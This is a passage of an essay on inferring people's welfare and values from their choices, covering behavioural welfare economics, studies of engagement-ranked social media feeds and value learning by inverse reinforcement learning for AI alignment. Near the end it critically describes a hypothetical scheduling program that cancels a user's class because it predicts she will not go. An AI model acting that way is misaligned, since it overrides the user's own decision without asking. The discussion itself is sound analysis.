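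The woman also can't settle the question by choosing which of her choices to trust. She would have to do this before Monday evening, and a decision made in advance can't show that such decisions are the better guide. Counting doesn't help much either, because the result may depend on what we count. She has many more opportunities to decide in advance, since she could commit herself to Monday's plan on any earlier day, but she may actually decide more often on the evening itself. And the best condition for deciding may be an unusual one, for instance if she understands her options only when someone explains them in a particular way.

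Admitting more situations can only remove rankings or leave them unchanged. Suppose her boss asks her in person to work late, and she agrees, although she could have gone to the gym or watched a film. If this choice is admissible, the criterion no longer ranks any of the three options above another.

Most people would want to exclude her agreement to her boss's request as the result of pressure. But she may have agreed because refusing would lose her some goodwill, in which case she wasn't choosing between the same options as before. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would remain if someone else chose for her, as a car's color would. She would still lose the goodwill if a friend turned the boss down for her, so that loss is part of the option. She would be spared the embarrassment of saying no to his face, so the embarrassment is an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel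 accept that other economists may draw the line elsewhere.

On this account, the main reason for excluding a choice is that the person misunderstood her options. What she chooses given her understanding of them does not count as a mistake. In one example, a man chooses one option when he hears both described, and the other when he has to read part of the description. If the room was dark when he had to read, we should go by the first choice. American visitors to Britain also make this kind of mistake when they look the wrong way and step in front of traffic, and nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit.

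This standard works well for the woman who wrongly thinks the bus won't come, but we can't use it to choose between Sunday and Monday unless temptation is also a failure to process information. Bernheim and Rangel argue that it is in the case of addiction. They cite evidence that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's system for predicting rewards when the user meets cues associated with the drug, and they would exclude choices made around those cues. An economist who thinks the user simply wants the drug very much would keep those choices. Neuroscientists can find out how the system behaves, but whether to treat its effect as a malfunction or a strong desire depends partly on what we think a good decision is.

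Bernheim and Rangel therefore want economists to state such exclusions and defend them. Anyone who disagrees can put the excluded choices back and see which conclusions change. For the gym member, excluding either day's choices would determine the answer.

### Using better-informed people as a benchmark

When nearly all of someone's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest substituting the choices of otherwise similar people whose decisions are sound. Bart Bronnenberg and colleagues did something like this with ordinary shoppers in 2015. They found that American pharmacists bought a national brand of headache remedy only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the average shopper. The store's own brand contains the same drug, so the most likely explanation is that many shoppers pay extra for the name because they don't know this.

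Hunt Allcott, Benjamin Lockwood and Dmitry Taubinsky applied the idea to sugary drinks in 2019. They surveyed about 18,000 American households whose grocery purchases a market research firm was already recording. The survey tested people's knowledge of nutrition and asked whether they drank sugary drinks more often than they should. They then estimated how purchases varied with knowledge and self-control among households that were alike in income, education, stated tastes and concern for health. From these estimates, they predicted that the average household would buy 31 to 37 per cent less if it had a dietitian's knowledge and no self-control problem.

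Treating this difference as a mistake requires assuming that people with more knowledge and self-control like sugary drinks as much as everyone else, after controlling for the other variables in the survey. Suppose that well-informed households buy 60 litres a year and others buy 90. If their tastes are the same, the mistake is 30 litres. But if people who dislike sweet drinks are more inclined to study nutrition, and would buy 15 litres less whatever they knew, the mistake is only 15 litres. Because the purchases are identical in both cases, no record of purchases can confirm the assumption, though asking people about their tastes makes it more believable.

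The pharmacists are a more convincing benchmark because the two pills do the same thing, which leaves less room for differences in taste. With drinks, the researcher also has to decide that a dietitian's choices are the right ones to copy. A dietitian knows better than most people what sugar does to the body, but this doesn't make her an authority on how much pleasure is worth a given risk. The measure of self-control relies on people's own opinion that they drink too much, so the researcher is giving some authority to what people say about their choices as well as to what informed people choose.

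### What people click on and what they say they want

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that in many papers on recommendation systems, the task is to show people whatever they are most likely to engage with, on the presumption that they find this most rewarding.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether users agree. They compared the posts selected by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm with those in a feed that shows the newest posts first. Without this comparison, an angry feed might reflect only how angry the available posts were. The researchers also registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results.

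Compared with the newest-first feed, the algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. They also didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them. This is good evidence that engagement is an unreliable guide to which political posts people say they want, though it doesn't show that they would rather have no algorithm at all.

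One explanation is that users are tempted by posts they think they would be better off without. But engagement may be poor evidence even of what they choose. Someone might reply to an insulting post to correct it. The post is already on her screen, so she is choosing whether to answer it, not whether to see it. A system that treats her reply as a vote for more such posts misidentifies her options, a mistake that Jeon and colleagues warn about.

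A question can be better evidence than a click because researchers can ask about exactly what they want to know, including posts the person has never seen. But answering usually requires no sacrifice, and people may describe themselves as they would like to be or forget how much they enjoy an argument. Their answers are more credible if they act on them when they get the chance, as most participants in *Digital Addiction* did when they set limits on their phones.

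Milli and colleagues also explored ranking posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may also have reinforced users' existing opinions. A person can sincerely prefer to read people who agree with her, and a feed that gives her more of them may leave her worse informed. Stated preferences can therefore improve the evidence about how someone ranks her options without showing that the top option is good for her. Milli and colleagues recommend balancing engagement against stated preferences, but someone has to choose how much weight to give each, because neither the clicks nor the users' answers determine it.

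### From her ranking to her good

The woman may prefer the gym to the sofa only because her brother owns the gym and needs customers. Since preferences needn't concern a person's own interests, Hausman rejects the idea that welfare consists in satisfying preferences. He thinks preferences can be evidence of welfare, provided people choose with their own benefit in mind, know the relevant facts and are good judges of what benefits them.

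The friend can check some of this by asking her why she goes and finding out whether she knows what regular exercise does for people her age. Establishing that she is a good judge is harder, because he needs some independent idea of what is good for her, though not a complete theory. If she has tried both kinds of evening many times and can say accurately how each leaves her feeling, her ranking is better evidence than that of someone who has never been to a gym.

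Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers whether AI systems should infer what people want by observing their behaviour and then help them get it. He accepts that such systems could respond quickly and use easily obtained data. But he objects that ordinary choices provide little evidence of what people want in situations they rarely face, such as emergencies, where a wrong decision may matter most.

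Gabriel's deeper objection is that it isn't clear why revealed preferences should have any authority over what such a system does. People sometimes prefer things that harm them, because of ignorance, addiction or impatience, or because they want to hurt themselves. They also have preferences about how other people live, and some of these are malicious. People's preferences also adapt to their circumstances, and Gabriel cites Sen's observation that someone who has had few opportunities may come to accept deprivations that a more fortunate person would not.

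A better model of error can deal with some of these cases, such as the smoker in denial about the risks. But it makes the problem of malice worse, because a system that accurately inferred whom someone wanted to hurt could help him do it more effectively.

Adaptation is especially difficult for Bernheim and Rangel's criterion. Suppose a woman grew up hearing that sport wasn't for people like her. She chooses the sofa on Sundays and Mondays, knows the gym's timetable and isn't tempted to do anything else. Her choices never conflict, so the sofa is better for her by this criterion. Anyone who disputes this has to argue that the way she came to prefer the sofa discredits the preference. But experience shapes everyone's tastes, and we can't dismiss them all. It would help to know whether she would change her mind after a few months at a gym where she felt welcome. If she did, we would still have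 to decide whether she had discovered what she had been missing or had adapted again.

A natural response is to use the preferences she would have if she were informed and rational. Gabriel points out that this means correcting the observed preferences rather than simply reading them from behaviour. The corrected preferences can also include harmful aims, since a person can know all the facts, reason perfectly and still want to hurt herself or someone else. Some philosophers hold that reason rules out worthless aims, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass, but there is little agreement about which aims are worthless.

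Gabriel finds more agreement about basic interests, including health, security, education and relationships. A system that served these interests would be less likely to help people harm themselves. But a list of interests won't always rank two evenings, since the gym may be better for her health and the sofa may be better for her relationships if her family is on it. Interests don't settle what anyone ought to do either, since stealing may be in someone's interest even though she isn't entitled to steal. Gabriel therefore favours guiding AI by principles drawn from people's beliefs about value, and he thinks the main difficulty is finding a fair way to choose them when people disagree.

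### Who supplies the values?

Some researchers also hope to learn people's values from behaviour. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers who care about efficiency and sustainability. The efficiency score reflects a route's travel time, and the sustainability score reflects its fuel use. A route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice as much weight as sustainability values the city route at $2 \times (-1.8) - 2.0 = -5.6$ and the motorway at $2 \times (-2.1) - 1.2 = -5.4$. She takes the motorway, although efficiency matters more to her and the city route is more efficient.

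An observer who sees only that she took the motorway can infer that, if sustainability has a weight of 1, the weight on efficiency is at most $0.8/0.3$, or about 2.7, since otherwise she would have driven through the city. He could narrow this range by observing more trips. The weight also depends on the units, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn. If someone doubled the efficiency scores by measuring time in units half as long, then with a weight of 2 she would drive through the city instead of taking the motorway.

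Someone has to list the values beforehand, here efficiency and sustainability, because the algorithm doesn't identify them itself. They can do this by, for example, talking to the people involved or analysing texts. Experts then compare pairs of routes by how well each serves a given value, and the algorithm learns a reward function for that value from their comparisons. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer from a driver's own routes how much weight she gives to each value.

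This division of labour improves on a single unlabelled reward because a driver can see what the weights are supposed to mean and object to them. But the labels are only as reliable as the assumptions that connect them to her behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that drivers choose rationally, that they add up their values with fixed weights, and that nobody wants less of any value on the list. They also assume that everyone understands the values in roughly the same way, though they acknowledge that this can fail. Fairness, for example, may mean a balance of give and take to one person and an equal share of the work to another.

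If a driver takes the motorway because she likes the coffee at the service station, and coffee isn't on the method's list of values, the method may infer that she cares about sustainability. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers in a road network modelled on Shanghai's. They leave for later work how well their model represents real people's value-based decisions. Even a method that worked perfectly would show which of the listed values influence a driver, but not whether she weighs them as she should.

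### The case for deferring to choice

Because so much of this depends on the analyst's judgement, it may seem better to let people have what they choose. One reason is respect for the woman's right to decide how she spends her evenings. If a friend pressures her into going to the gym, she may become healthier and still have a legitimate complaint. She has this right even if she chooses badly, so evidence that she is making a mistake doesn't automatically override it. Respect is a weaker reason when someone doesn't know what they are doing. For example, few people would object to pulling back a tourist who was about to step into traffic without realising it.

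The other reason is distrust of whoever would overrule her. An analyst may be mistaken about which of her choices are errors, or may gain from calling them errors. A gym owner, for example, could profit if staying at home were judged irrational. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim defends his approach with Rangel partly on the ground that it respects choice directly, without "potentially unverifiable assumptions" about what people are trying to achieve. An economist who uses it can't invent a utility function for someone that conflicts with everything she does.

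These are good reasons for leaving people's choices alone when they agree with one another. When the choices conflict, someone may still have to act. Twitter has to put some post at the top of the feed, and the cafeteria has to put either cake or fruit at the front of the counter. If the manager knows that people take whatever is at the front, he can't justify putting the cake there by saying he is only giving them what they choose.

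Respect for choice also supports inverse reinforcement learning less than it might seem to. Suppose a scheduling program infers from the woman's log that the journey has a reward of −4.70, and cancels her place in Monday's class because she probably won't go. The program has predicted her choice and made it for her, which isn't the same as deferring to it. Monday might have been one of the few evenings when she would have gone. To respect her choice, the program would have to keep the place open or ask her. It could still use the inferred reward to decide when to send a reminder or which classes to mention first.

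A doctor treating an unconscious patient cannot ask her what she wants, but still has to act on some view of what she would want and of what would be good for her. If the patient left no instructions, her earlier decisions about her own treatment may be the best evidence of what she would want, provided she understood her options when she made them.
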